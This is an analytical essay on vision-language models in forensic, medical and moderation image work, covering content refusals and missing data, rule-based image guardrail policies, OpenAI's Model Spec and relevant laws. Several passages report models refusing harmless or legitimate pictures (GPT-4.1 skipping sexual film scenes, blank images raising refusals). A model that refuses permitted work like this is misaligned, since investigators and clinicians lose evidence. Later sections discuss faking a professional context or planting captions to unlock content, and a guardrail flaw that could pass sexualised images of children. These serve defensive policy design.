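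In *AI as a decision support tool in forensic image analysis*, Farber (2025) took 30 crime-scene pictures from the internet, edited out identifiable people and places, and gave them to ChatGPT-4, Claude and Gemini in April 2024, prompting the models to work as forensic investigators. Ten retired members of the Israel Police's forensic division rated the reports 7.4 out of 10 for overall reliability. Reports on homicide scenes scored highest, at 7.8, and those on arson scenes lowest, at 7.1. The chatbots took under two minutes per picture, compared with about 42 for a human expert.

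Farber sorted the models' errors into four types: misidentified objects, missed evidence, unfounded conclusions and wrong estimates of size or distance. None of these covers refusals. If the experts had given refused homicide pictures the lowest mark, the average for homicides would probably have suffered, so refusals were either rare or left out before the experts saw the reports. The study doesn't show which. Farber argues that such tools might meet the Daubert standard, an American test for admitting scientific evidence in court, partly because their error rates can be measured. But an error rate that leaves out refused pictures would give a court an incomplete account of the method.

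*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Forensic Science and Medicine* tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 847 exam-style questions, some with images, from nine areas of forensic science. Newer generations of models did better. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped most models with text and multiple-choice questions, but not with images or open questions.

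The abstract doesn't mention refusals, but it does say that performance stayed stable across the nine areas. This is some indirect reassurance, because if the models had declined most questions in a particularly gory area and the researchers had scored those as wrong, results there should have dropped. A few refusals in each area could still have gone unnoticed, and exam pictures may be milder than those in a case file.

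### Searching a seized phone

Forensic software has sorted pictures automatically for years. Magnet Axiom, one of the main products, added image categories in 2018. The early classifiers covered only a fixed list of subjects (weapons, drugs, pornography and child abuse), so an investigator who needed every picture of a particular red car had to search by hand.

In *Needle in a case*, Faber, Żurek and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of searching about 82,500 pictures in ordinary language, using 33 queries. In the first, Google's open vision-language model PaliGemma 2 writes a caption for each picture, and an ordinary text search then runs on the captions. The second uses CLIP, a model that converts both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and ranks the pictures by how closely their numbers match those of the phrase.

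The collection held 440 pictures of a man holding a pistol. The caption search found five of them, or 55 after the team added synonyms, while CLIP placed 182 among its first 440 results. The captions were often accurate but used different words from the query, such as "person" instead of "man". But for the query "person holding a rifle", CLIP placed none of the 43 matching pictures among its first 43 results. Faber and colleagues blame the misses on wording and training data, and don't report refusals.

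However, only one of the two designs can refuse a picture. CLIP writes no answer, so it has no way to refuse. If a captioning model refuses, the picture gets no useful caption and disappears from every later search, not only searches for weapons. An investigator searching for a car, for example, could miss a photograph of a shooting that also shows the car.

Faber and colleagues note that software vendors reveal little about the models they use, so an examiner may not know which kind of model a product uses. Some products, such as BelkaGPT, run offline, while Cellebrite's Guardian uses generative AI in Amazon's cloud. If a product sends pictures to an outside provider's general model, it may be subject to that provider's filters and refusals.

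Models can also fail to answer for reasons other than policy. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Context-Aware Forensic Image Interpretation* used 434 pictures from mobile devices to test whether Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and the open model LLaVA could find military personnel among civilians and uniformed mannequins. Gemini found 99% of the soldiers, LLaVA 98% and GPT-4o 91%. But only 67% to 69% of the pictures each model marked as military showed real soldiers, mainly because the models mistook mannequins for soldiers.

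The published rates imply that roughly 190 of the pictures showed soldiers, so GPT-4o missed about 17 and Gemini about two. The abstract doesn't report whether any of GPT-4o's misses were refusals.

The researchers then added a layer of specialised AI agents that checked for mannequins and abstained when the evidence was weak. By the same arithmetic, false alarms fell from about 85 with Gemini alone to between 15 and 20. The share of soldiers found fell to 73% or 74%, so the system missed about 50. The paper calls this a slight decrease, justified by more reliable results. That may be true when the output goes straight into a court report, but an examiner doing a first search of a phone would probably rather dismiss 85 mannequins than miss 50 soldiers. The agents abstained because the evidence was weak, not because of a content rule, but in either case the examiner loses the pictures unless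 the software lists those it left undecided.

### What GPT-4.1 refused to rate

In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could replace volunteers who rate film scenes for psychology experiments. The model rated 138 social features, such as whether people were crying, touching or being aggressive, in 234 short clips, mainly from Hollywood films, and 468 still images taken from those clips. The human ratings had cost over $10,000, and the model's cost about $100.

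The team first used GPT-4 Turbo, which rated every clip. In 2025 they repeated the work with GPT-4.1, which agreed better with the human ratings (a correlation of 0.79, up from 0.63) but refused scenes with sexual material. The researchers resubmitted what it refused and collected five full sets of ratings. Some refused pictures went through on a later attempt, but six clips, all containing sex, received no rating in any of the five rounds.

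Seventeen of the still images never received a rating. Of these, twelve contained sex, two contained blood, one showed a man about to hang himself, and two showed people in everyday activities. An older model had also failed on some images with sex and blood, so the change between versions was clearest for the clips.

The 17 images are only 3.6% of the total, which most researchers would accept as a minor loss in a study of film in general. But Santavirta and colleagues write that they could not collect data for most of the images containing sex, so a study of sexual behaviour on screen would have lost most of its material.

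Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself. If a model lost 3.6% of pictures to server errors, the remaining pictures would still represent the whole set, and the examiner could estimate how many of each kind were missing. Refusals that depend on content invalidate that estimate, because the remaining pictures are systematically milder.

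The gaps may also have distorted the study's later results. The team used both sets of ratings to predict brain activity in 97 people who watched film clips. On average, the brain maps based on the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those based on human ratings, but for nudity the correlation was only 0.29. Santavirta and colleagues think content filtering most likely explains the poor matches for harassment, physical aggression and sexual arousal. Filtering seems to be only part of the explanation, since daydreaming and ignoring someone also matched poorly, and no filter blocks those.

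Other experiments confirm that a picture can make a model refuse a harmless question. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that ten open models refused between 3.5% and 41.6% of harmless questions when a harmful image came with them, and between 0.9% and 6.1% with no image. Even a blank image can increase refusals. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the open model Kimi-VL refused 5.8% of 1,319 harmless requests as plain text, 23.0% with a blank image attached and 24.3% with a photograph. Some refusals that look like a reaction to a gruesome picture may therefore be a reaction to any picture, and an examiner could check by sending the same question with a blank image.

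### A worked example with two phones

Suppose the police seize two phones in an assault case. Each holds 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show the victim's injuries. The examiner runs the first phone's pictures through a model that refuses none of them. Before the second phone is ready, the provider updates the model, which now refuses 30% of pictures with injuries and 1% of all others. For simplicity, the model recognises injuries perfectly in every picture it accepts. All the numbers are invented.

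| Invented figures | First phone | Second phone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pictures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pictures showing the injuries | 100 | 100 |
| Injury pictures refused | 0 | 30 |
| Other pictures refused | 0 | 99 |
| All refusals | 0 (0%) | 129 (1.3%) |
| Injury pictures found | 100 | 70 |

The report on the second phone could accurately list 98.7% of the pictures as processed, even though the software missed 30% of the relevant ones. Someone comparing the two reports might conclude that the first owner was more interested in the injuries than the second, when the phones hold the same number of pictures and only the model has changed.

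The overall refusal rate is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the share of pictures that are relevant, *r* is the refusal rate for those pictures and *s* is the refusal rate for the rest. When *p* is small, as on most phones, *r* hardly affects the overall rate. Even if the model refused every injury picture on the second phone, the overall rate would be only about 2%.

The problem is easy to fix if the software keeps a list of refusals. Of the 129 refused pictures, 30 (23%) show injuries, compared with 1% of all pictures on the phone. A person could look through all 129 in a few minutes and recover everything lost to refusals. The software must not file a refused picture under "nothing found", and it should store the refusal message, because a server error and a content refusal call for different responses. Resubmitting refused pictures can also help, as it did with the film scenes, but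 the examiner must record every attempt. Otherwise a second examiner who follows the same steps may get a different set of pictures.

Preventing the change between phones is harder. Some providers let operators request a dated version of a model that stays the same, while other model names point to whatever version is current. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, used a dated version of GPT-4o but could only get Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under names that were not fixed, so it recorded the dates of use. Even a fixed version might not be enough, because a provider could change the filters in front of the model without changing the model. An examiner could run the same small set of test pictures before each batch. If the refusals change, the earlier phones need to be examined again.

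Santavirta and colleagues had the same worry. They expect later models to keep the abilities of earlier ones, and are more concerned that providers will change what content they accept. Their ideal is an open model without content filters, but they say running one takes more computing power than most researchers have. Computing power is less of an obstacle for a specialised task. The captioning model in the phone-search test has only 3 billion parameters, small enough for a single ordinary graphics card. But it took 27.5 hours to caption the whole collection, which CLIP processed in less than six minutes.

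### Should detection be permissive and generation strict?

The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, argues that providers make a basic mistake when they apply the same limits to detecting harmful content and to generating it. Recognising an existing violent image, unlike generating a new one, does not add to the violent images in the world, and blocking recognition only hides the image from people who might act on it. Providers should therefore make detection as accurate as possible and err on the side of safety in generation.

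GDELT made this argument after testing models on pictures of protests. Several models described protests against LGBTQ+ rights as protests in favour of them. One labelled footage of government forces violently suppressing women's protests in Iran as "supporting women's rights", so a search for government crackdowns returned nothing. GDELT blames the training that providers use to remove bias, partly because some models had given accurate answers before they received more of it. GDELT doesn't name the models or publish counts, so its explanation is hard to check. If it is right, this failure is worse for an investigator than a refusal, because a wrong label produces no error message to follow up. GDELT adds that some providers avoid the problem by rejecting whole classes of pictures, such as those of people, protests or news events.

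The distinction between detecting and producing works well for a classifier that returns a label, but less well for a vision-language model, which reports on a picture by generating text. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that some users upload child sexual abuse material to ChatGPT and ask for detailed descriptions of it, while others upload it as part of a sexual role-play. The image already exists and the request is formally for analysis, but the answer would be new abusive text. OpenAI screens uploads for such material so that the model does not comply (a later section deals with images of children).

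How much detail a model should give about an image depends on who receives it and why. A rule that allowed labels but forbade descriptions would work for a moderator, who often needs only "nudity, medical, no sexual activity", but not for a pathologist, who needs the size, shape and edges of a wound in as much detail as the picture allows. A detailed description of a stab wound is ordinary in an autopsy report but might not be acceptable in a chat with a stranger who repeatedly asks for it. A provider therefore can't decide how much detail to allow just by calling the task detection.

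A model can also do harm by detecting images, even if it doesn't describe them. A government could use a safety filter that identifies images of violence against women's rights protests to collect pictures of protesters it wants to find, although GDELT finds it hard to imagine how such a filter could damage society. In the test on military personnel, the models also had to say which country a soldier came from, and Gemini was right 79% of the time. That answer would be useful to both a war crimes investigator and an army searching captured phones.

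GDELT's asymmetry still holds in a narrower form. Blocking recognition doesn't remove an image that already exists, so a provider needs a more specific reason to block recognition than the image being unpleasant. Examples include a request to sexualise the person in the picture or to identify someone who could come to harm. The presence of a wound or a gun isn't enough by itself. Image editing falls under the stricter rules because it produces a new picture, and a later section covers its misuse.

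### A medical exception that automation missed

Moderation seems to be the easiest case for permissive detection because the model only has to choose from a list of labels, but the system still needs a rule for posts the model refuses to label. If it treats a refusal as a violation, it will remove harmless posts along with harmful ones. Two of the 17 images that GPT-4.1 never rated showed people in everyday activities, and the rest came from films made for ordinary audiences. If the system treats a refusal as "no violation found", the worst posts may stay up. Sending refused posts to human moderators avoids both errors but exposes the moderators to the images that automation was meant to spare them.

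Some researchers convert pictures into words first. *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, a study of harmful suicide content, compared giving a model no image information, a description written by GPT-4, or the same description after a person had corrected it. The study also tested each option with the original image attached. A written description lets a text model judge a post without seeing the picture. However, the model that writes the description still has to accept the picture, and if it leaves out a blade or a caption, the text model can't take that detail into account.

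In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs of symptoms showed uncovered female nipples. The automated system of Facebook, which owned Instagram, removed the post for nudity, even though Facebook's rules allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer awareness. Facebook restored the post after the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, selected the case. In January 2021, the Board ruled that the removal had been wrong.

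The system recognised the trigger but missed the exemption, even though the picture included a Portuguese heading about breast cancer that showed the exemption applied. The Board recommended that Facebook improve its automatic detection of text on images so that the system would stop wrongly flagging posts that raise awareness of the disease.

The case also shows that an exception can appear in one version of a rule but not another. Facebook's detailed standards included an exception for breast cancer awareness, but Instagram's shorter guidelines for users did not state it, and the Board asked the company to correct that. A user who read only the short version could reasonably have thought the removal was right, and a model given that version as its policy could have classified the image as a violation.

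A current vision-language model could read the Portuguese heading and connect it with the photographs, which the 2020 system failed to do. It would still need a policy that includes the exception. It would also need to receive the post, which a nudity filter placed in front of the model would block.

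## Writing the deployment context into a rule

Facebook's detailed standards allowed the breast cancer post that its software removed, while Instagram's shorter guidelines seemed to forbid it. Studying the photographs more closely could not have resolved this conflict. The case fits Song and colleagues' definition of acceptability as a relation between an image and the policy in force. Under that definition, nobody can say whether a picture is harmful until they know which policy applies.

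A filter with a fixed policy applies the same boundary between safe and unsafe images everywhere. Under the relational definition, a guardrail model receives the policy along with the image and has to use both. Every policy still includes the fixed limits, which are prohibitions that no operator, user or stated context can switch off. But operators now have to write down what they want blocked and in which circumstances, a job they could previously leave to the filter's vendor.

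### Context inside and outside the picture

A viewer can recognise an anatomical chart as teaching material from its labels, arrows and plain background, whether it appears on a hospital website or in a stranger's message. A clinical photograph often has no such markers. A picture of a genital rash is clinical because of the account that sent it, the referral it belongs to and the doctor who will read the answer, none of which are visible in the picture.

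Every exemption in Song and colleagues' catalogue depends on what is visible in the image. The AI annotators must judge each fact "based ONLY on what you can see", so the deployment context matters only when someone chooses a policy. A hospital declares its purpose by choosing the medical policy, but each picture must still show evidence of that purpose to qualify for an exemption. Charts do this easily, but ordinary patient photographs may not.

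A rule could instead take the deployment as a separate input. If *A*(*x*) stands for the recorded facts about image *x*, and *d* for facts about the deployment, such as "this picture arrived through the hospital's referral system", the decision becomes *f*(*A*(*x*), *d*) rather than *f*(*A*(*x*)). The operator's software supplies *d*, so a plain photograph no longer has to look medical to be treated as medical. Someone who adds the words "medical education" to an ordinary nude photograph might change *A*(*x*), but not *d*. The decision still depends on the accuracy of the software's information, and the next section covers how to check it.

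Image guardrails have used written policies since at least 2024, when LlavaGuard appeared. Song and colleagues credit it with letting operators customise its safety categories. The first version of its policy had nine categories, each with a list of what an image should not show and a list of what it can show. Under nudity, the first list included exposed breasts and genitals, and the second included educational content about the human body. A textbook photograph of a breast lump fits both lists, and the policy had no rule for which takes precedence. It did have a rule for artistic nudity, which was acceptable only without visible genitalia. Song and colleagues avoid such ambiguity, at least in the final decision, by having a computer apply each rule as a logical formula.

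### How the rules reach a decision

The first step is to record facts without judging them. Song and colleagues divide visual safety into seven categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands and copyright, cultural and religious sensitivity, privacy, and text in images. Three AI models answer 53 yes-or-no questions about each picture, such as whether it shows exposed genitals, a real weapon or a licence plate, and the majority answer counts. Across 8,973 images, the three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers. They can still all make the same mistake, such as failing to recognise an unlabelled picture of surgery as medical.

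A rule then uses the recorded answers to decide whether to block or pass the image. Each policy has its own rule for one category, and the same answers always give the same result. So if a decision looks wrong, an auditor can tell whether a model misread the image or someone wrote a bad rule. With a filter that only returns a score, the auditor usually can't tell these errors apart.

Finally, the system blocks the image if the decision in any of the seven categories is a block (a logical OR). Nudity and violence have five evaluation policies each, and the other categories have three to five, so an operator could assemble 13,500 different sets of seven policies, one per category.

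Because the categories are joined by OR, a medical exemption in one has no effect in the other six. One privacy policy, for banks that check customers' identity, blocks every picture that does not show an identity document or bank card. A hospital that combined it with the medical nudity policy would block almost every clinical photograph. Nobody would choose that combination on purpose, but milder conflicts are easy to miss. The street-view privacy policy would block a photograph of a rash on a recognisable face, and a cultural policy for formal Japanese settings would block one that shows a patient's tattoo.

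When the three models reach no majority on a fact, the system treats it as absent. Song and colleagues call this conservative, which is true for exemptions, because an uncertain medical setting can't exempt a picture. But it makes triggers more permissive, because an uncertain weapon is ignored. No unresolved answers remained in the published data, so this choice didn't affect the benchmark. A hospital or laboratory should probably treat "unknown" as a third answer and send the picture to a person.

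### A surgical photograph under three nudity policies

Suppose a surgeon photographs a breast operation, and the picture shows a nipple and opened tissue. The picture matches two triggers in the catalogue's nudity category, exposed nipples and "visually disturbing tissue", which covers ulcerated skin, severe skin conditions and internal organs. Policy A is a general standard for social media, policy B is a strict family standard, and policy C is for medical and educational use.

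| | Policy A: social media | Policy B: family | Policy C: medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph printed in a textbook, with labels | Block | Block | Pass |
| The same photograph straight from the camera | Block | Block | Block, unless the annotators recognise it as medical |

Policies A and B each block both versions on two grounds, the nipple and the tissue. Policy C has no clause against disturbing images of tissue, and it allows the nipple if the picture counts as medical or educational. The textbook page clearly qualifies, but the camera version may not, because the exemption is defined narrowly and doesn't clearly cover a surgical team's working photographs.

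If the operation were on the abdomen, with no nipple or genitals visible, policy C would allow both versions because neither would need an exemption. A model following this policy could accept a hospital's gallbladder photographs and reject its breast photographs, with no medical reason for the difference.

The textbook page also falls under the violence category, which includes real scenes with bleeding or exposed organs. Of the five violence policies in the evaluation, only the one for adult-only platforms would allow the page, while those for social media, schools, journalism and gaming would block it. The hospital would therefore have to combine a medical nudity policy with a violence policy that also allows animal cruelty and the promotion of eating disorders.

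### Two faults in the catalogue

Each policy in the catalogue has a description in plain English and an executable rule. Policy A's description lists "medical/educational content" as allowed, but its rule has no medical exemption. The rule blocks exposed genitals unless the picture is art or shows cultural or sporting nudity, and it blocks disturbing tissue without exception.

The description is also inconsistent, because its list of blocked content mentions only the exceptions for art, culture and sport. A careful reader could defend either allowing or blocking an anatomical chart that shows genitals. The benchmark takes its correct answer, to block, from the rule, so a model that relied on the description's list of allowed content would lose marks for following the policy as written.

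A short program could find such faults by checking every combination of answers. The nudity category has ten yes-or-no attributes, so there are only 1,024 combinations. Under policy A, changing the medical answer from no to yes never changes the decision. If a policy's description includes a medical exemption, this result should alert the writer to a fault. Policy B gives the same result, but it is not a fault there because, according to B's description, medical context does not override the policy's prohibitions.

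One way to repair Policy A is to copy the wording of the catalogue's policy for lingerie shops, which allows medical content only when it doesn't trigger any of the blocked conditions. Another is to change the rule so that medical context cancels both the nudity trigger and the tissue trigger. A platform with Facebook's exception for breast cancer awareness, for example, would need the second repair.

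The fault in policy C is more serious. The catalogue has a single attribute for child sexual safety, which is true if a picture sexualises a minor but also if it merely shows a nude child, as a chart of the stages of puberty might. The six other nudity policies block any picture with this attribute. A medical policy that did the same would lose its paediatric material, so in policy C, medical context cancels the attribute. But this lifts the ban on sexualised images as well as the ban on nudity. A sexualised picture of a child could pass if it looked like health education and set off no other trigger.

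Other triggers would catch some of these pictures, because Policy C still blocks sexually suggestive acts, sex toys and deep kissing in any context. But the attribute also covers children in adult-style lingerie, and such a picture may contain none of the three.

Splitting the attribute repairs the rule. Let *S* mean that the picture sexualises a minor, *N* that it shows a nude child without sexualisation, and *M* that it is medical or educational. The existing clause blocks a picture if (*S* or *N*) and not *M*. The repaired clause blocks it if *S* or (*N* and not *M*).

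| Picture | Existing clause | Repaired clause |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chart of a nude child, not sexualised | Pass | Pass |
| Nude child, not sexualised, no medical setting | Block | Block |
| Sexualised picture of a child, presented as medical | Pass | Block |
| Sexualised picture of a child, no medical setting | Block | Block |

Only the third decision changes. The split would also help policies that are now too strict. The catalogue's policy for creative communities allows medical nudity in adults but blocks the puberty chart, and with two attributes it could allow both without weakening its ban on sexualised images. The cost is that annotators have to tell *S* from *N*, and a wrong "no" for *S* is a very serious error. Uncertain cases should stay blocked until a qualified person has looked at them. (A later section covers which images of children a service may handle at all.)

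Policy C has a smaller problem of the same sort. The catalogue lists spreading the legs as an example of a sexually suggestive act, and policy C has no medical exemption for such acts. Patients often have to take that position for a genital examination. A sensible annotator would not consider this suggestive, but one that matched the picture against the examples might block a page from a gynaecology textbook.

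### No policy for forensic work

The catalogue has seven violence policies, including two that Song and colleagues used only for training. The seven cover social media, schools, journalism, gaming, adult-only platforms, military history and animal welfare. None is for police or forensic work. Of the five evaluation policies, only the journalism policy exempts medical context, and only for self-harm and suicide.

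A crime laboratory could not use any of the seven policies in the catalogue, because each would block its homicide photographs, its suicide photographs or both. The adult-only and military history policies allow photographs of real violence but block suicide. The journalism policy allows real violence only in news or historical records, which excludes unpublished evidence photographs, and allows suicide only in medical or mental-health education.

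In forensic work, the distinction also can't always be made in advance. When a body arrives with a gunshot wound to the head, the examiner often has to find out whether the person was murdered. Applying a rule that treats suicide and homicide differently would require knowing the answer before the examiner saw the evidence.

### Specifications for a clinic and a laboratory

Operators who can't find a suitable policy have to write one. The two policies below are examples, and local law on health records or criminal evidence will usually set the actual retention periods.

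| | Dermatology service | Crime laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Clinicians signed in to the service; patients have no direct access | Examiners assigned to the case |
| Task | Describe skin changes and list possible diagnoses | Find, label and describe possible evidence |
| Image source | The service's own referral system | Seized devices, crime scenes and autopsies, with a case number for each picture |
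| Content allowed | Nudity, genitals, wounds, ulcers, faces, tattoos | Injuries, corpses, suicide, weapons, drugs, extremist symbols, adult nudity |
| Permitted outputs | Clinical description, possible diagnoses, and a note of what the picture can't show | Labels, neutral descriptions, visible wound features, and a list of every picture the model declined |
| Forbidden outputs | New or edited pictures; the patient's identity | New or edited pictures; a person's identity, unless the case authorises the search |
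| Retention | The clinic keeps the picture in the patient's record; the provider deletes its copy after answering | The laboratory keeps the picture, answer, model version and log with the case file; the provider deletes its copy |
| Fixed limits | No sexualised description of anyone; no sexualisation of minors | The same; suspected child abuse material goes to a separate authorised process |

The row on image sources replaces the exemption for visible medical context. In the dermatology service, the rule can block nudity and disturbing tissue unless the picture came through the referral system. It then allows a referred close-up of a genital rash even if no labels or ruler are visible, but blocks the same picture from a public web form. The rule against sexualised images of minors applies regardless of source.

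A narrow service can also reject harmless pictures because they are irrelevant. A photograph of a handgun is irrelevant to a skin referral, but in a forensic laboratory it may be the most important picture on a phone under examination. The privacy policy for banks takes this approach to an extreme by accepting only identity documents and bank cards. A clinical service that accepts only photographs of skin is also of little use to someone who wants to turn it into a general tool. The rejection message should state the real reason, so that the clinician knows whether to send another picture or complain about the filter.

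Most of the laboratory's restrictions concern what the model may produce, since evidence can show almost anything. A rule of the form *f*(*A*(*x*)) can't express these restrictions because it depends only on the image. It gives the same decision whether the examiner asks for a count of the visible wounds or for an edited picture with the victim undressed. The rule needs the request as a third input, *q*, which makes it *f*(*A*(*x*), *d*, *q*).

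The model's provider doesn't need to keep a clinic patient's photograph after the model has answered, and a stored copy could leak. But a court may ask how the forensic laboratory's software missed a picture, so the laboratory needs a record of the model's answer, its version and any refusals. The laboratory can keep this record itself, without leaving the evidence on the provider's computers.

Either specification should come with a few test pictures and the decision the operator expects for each. The most useful are policy flips, pictures that should pass in one service and fail in the other. For example, a suicide photograph should pass in the laboratory and fail in the clinic. If it fails in both, someone has probably reused a general violence rule, and the test lets the laboratory find the mistake before it loses any evidence.

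### How OpenAI's rules treat a stated context

An operator's specification takes effect only within the provider's own rules. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave and who can change that behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI still described it as its formal framework in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The Spec gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can override a system rule. Below these are instructions from developers (called operators here), then those from users, and finally guidelines, which context is enough to override.

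The rule on erotica and extreme gore is at the system level, so a hospital can't switch it off. But the rule has exceptions for "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate", and the hospital's instructions can show that one applies. A good instruction would therefore describe the deployment (the users are dermatologists, the photographs come from referrals, the task is to list possible diagnoses) rather than tell the model to ignore its rules.

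The introduction to that part of the document mentions medical contexts, and one of its examples is an ordinary question about sexual intercourse, which the model should answer. It doesn't mention forensic work, so a crime laboratory would have to rely on the mention of science or "other contexts", which probably cover it but leave the judgement to the model.

The rule restricts what a model generates, including text descriptions. It does not forbid the model to look at a picture, so it doesn't require an OpenAI model to refuse to examine a clinical photograph merely because it shows genitals. If a model does refuse for that reason, a separate filter may have caused it, or the model may not be behaving as OpenAI intends. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match the document, and that it may also block requests by other means.

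Moderators have firmer support from a root rule that requires the model to comply with limited requests to transform or analyse sensitive content that the user has supplied, including requests to classify it. OpenAI reasons that a translation or label gives little dangerous help to a user who already has the material, and it names content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses. GDELT makes much the same argument for permissive detection.

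This permission covers only material from the user's input. The model may not add forbidden content or fill in missing parts, even for research that seems legitimate. The rule's examples are a translation and a list of alumni, so applying it to photographs takes some interpretation. A label such as "nudity, medical" fits easily. But a diagnosis goes beyond what the picture literally contains, and a pathologist's detailed account of a wound might count as gore in text. The exception for scientific and other appropriate contexts would be a safer basis for both.

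By default, OpenAI gives no authority to instructions in images or quoted text, so they rank below the operator's instructions. The model should therefore not obey an instruction in a caption to treat a photograph as medical, though it can still use the caption as a clue to what the photograph shows.

OpenAI also tells its models not to ask about users' intentions when deciding whether to refuse a possibly illicit request. If the intention is unclear and nothing else forbids an answer, the model should usually assume the best and comply. A clinician may therefore never get to explain a question that looks suspicious, which is another reason for the operator to state the context in advance.

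Only OpenAI can vary a system rule, either for a single product or for one group of users, such as teenagers. It has been able to make this distinction since September 2025, when it put root rules above system rules instead of giving both equal authority. In principle, OpenAI could relax the gore rule for a vetted forensic product and leave the consumer version of ChatGPT unchanged. In the October 2025 document, it said it was exploring ways to let developers and users generate erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings, while keeping a hard line against sexual deepfakes.

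OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes concerned teenagers, and neither set of notes lists a change to the rule on erotica and gore. Both mention small edits without describing them, so an operator should check the current wording before relying on an exception.

These levels are specific to one company, so the same specification may not have the same effect with Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. An operator that changes provider should run its test pictures again. Controls also differ in what they let an operator specify. OpenAI's strictness setting for generated images, for example, gives a hospital no way to explain who is asking or why.

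### Legal exceptions that depend on purpose

Lawmakers also have to decide when a purpose excuses an otherwise forbidden picture. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to knowingly publish real or realistically forged intimate images of identifiable people online. For a real image of an adult, the prosecution has to show, among other things, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. For a forgery, it has to show lack of consent instead of a reasonable expectation of privacy.

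The Act exempts lawfully authorised investigations by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. It also exempts reasonable, good-faith disclosures to the police, in legal proceedings, for medical education, diagnosis or treatment, or for another legitimate medical, scientific or educational purpose. These exceptions depend on who discloses the image, to whom and why. A surgeon's unlabelled photograph can qualify, although it might fail the visible test in policy C. Adding a medical caption to an image published out of revenge would not make the disclosure reasonable or in good faith.

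The exceptions to the two offences include publications that count as child pornography under federal law, because other statutes already prohibit them. The Act also states that it does not limit those statutes. A program that copied the list of exceptions as "allowed content" would therefore permit illegal material.

The exceptions protect people from prosecution for publishing an image. They don't oblige a provider to let its model analyse one, so a hospital can't use the Act to demand that the provider switch off a filter. Sending a photograph to a closed diagnostic service may not even count as publication. The exceptions are still a useful template for a written policy, since they specify a recipient and a purpose and require good faith.

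The Act's separate rules on removing images have no exceptions for medicine or law enforcement. A platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to locate the image, and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. The duty applies mainly to services that are open to the public and exist for user-generated content. It excludes email and would not normally cover a hospital's internal archive.

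The two parts can therefore give different answers for the same picture. A doctor who posts a patient's photograph on a public teaching forum may have a defence against prosecution, but the forum must still remove the picture if the patient sends a valid request. Forty-eight hours may be too short to investigate the doctor's motives. The Act also protects platforms from liability for removing material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, so a moderator has little legal reason to keep a doubtful picture up. A moderation system needs separate rules for removing a post after a valid request and for referring its author to the police.

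Minnesota's law on "nudification", the use of software to undress people in pictures, took effect in August 2026 and appears to apply regardless of purpose. Masnick and Moody, in *Nudification stories*, criticise it as far too broad. The law covers the genital area, groin, buttocks, breast and inner thigh, and it applies even if the person pictured did not object. The legal expert Kathryn Tewson reads it as prohibiting xAI's chatbot Grok from putting her in a bikini at her own request.

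xAI, which is challenging the law after people used Grok to undress others, including children, told the court that the law has no exemption for medical, scientific or educational images. The company has an obvious interest in a broad reading, because that makes the law easier to attack. It contrasts the law with the state's earlier statute on sharing intimate images, which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld in 2020 partly because it required a lack of consent and contained exemptions. Masnick and Moody report that a federal judge refused in September to suspend the new law while the case continues, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

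A law about altering pictures would not seem to cover a dermatology assistant that only writes text. If xAI's reading is right, the law may cover a surgeon's use of an image model to show a patient the likely result of a breast reconstruction, even though the patient asked for the picture and nobody else will see it. Even if the hospital's policy and the provider's rules both permitted the edit, they would not protect the provider from the statute.

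## Checking that a claimed context is true

In the dermatology specification above, the hospital's software reports to the provider that a photograph came through the referral system. The provider can't check this directly, because it receives only an account name, some instructions and a picture. Someone who collects intimate photographs of strangers could send the same instructions with one of those photographs. A rule that depends on the deployment therefore needs some evidence that the deployment is as described.

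The table lists five kinds of evidence, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | What it proves | Who can fake it | Cost to honest users | Personal data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | Someone typed it | Anyone | A few words | None |
| The operator's instructions | Whoever controls the account describes the service this way | Any developer with an account | Almost nothing | None about the user |
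| A contract or approved account | The provider has looked at an organisation or person and can hold them responsible | A front company, or an outsider using an approved account | Days or weeks of review, plus legal terms | Company records, often the applicant's identity document |
| A checked professional licence | A named person may practise a profession | Someone using a real clinician's details | No access for people without a recognised licence | Name and licence number, sometimes more |
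| A signed credential sent with each request | A known issuer vouches for a particular fact and has not withdrawn it | Someone who steals the signing key or deceives the issuer | Compatible devices and a way to recover lost keys | Possibly only the fact itself, though the issuer holds more |

The order is approximate, because a provider that reviews contracts carefully may learn more than one that accepts a licence number without checking whose it is.

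### Claims and instructions

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, shows how easy it is to make a professional claim in a prompt. The study used a language model to sort conversations into those with health professionals and those with patients. The model's instructions treat claiming to be a doctor, writing "my patient" or discussing ICD-10 codes, the standard codes for diagnoses, as strong signs of a professional. That is reasonable for sorting old conversations, since few of those users had a reason to lie. If the same signs were used to control access, impostors could copy them. The check would also misjudge some honest people, such as a paediatrician asking about their own child's cough.

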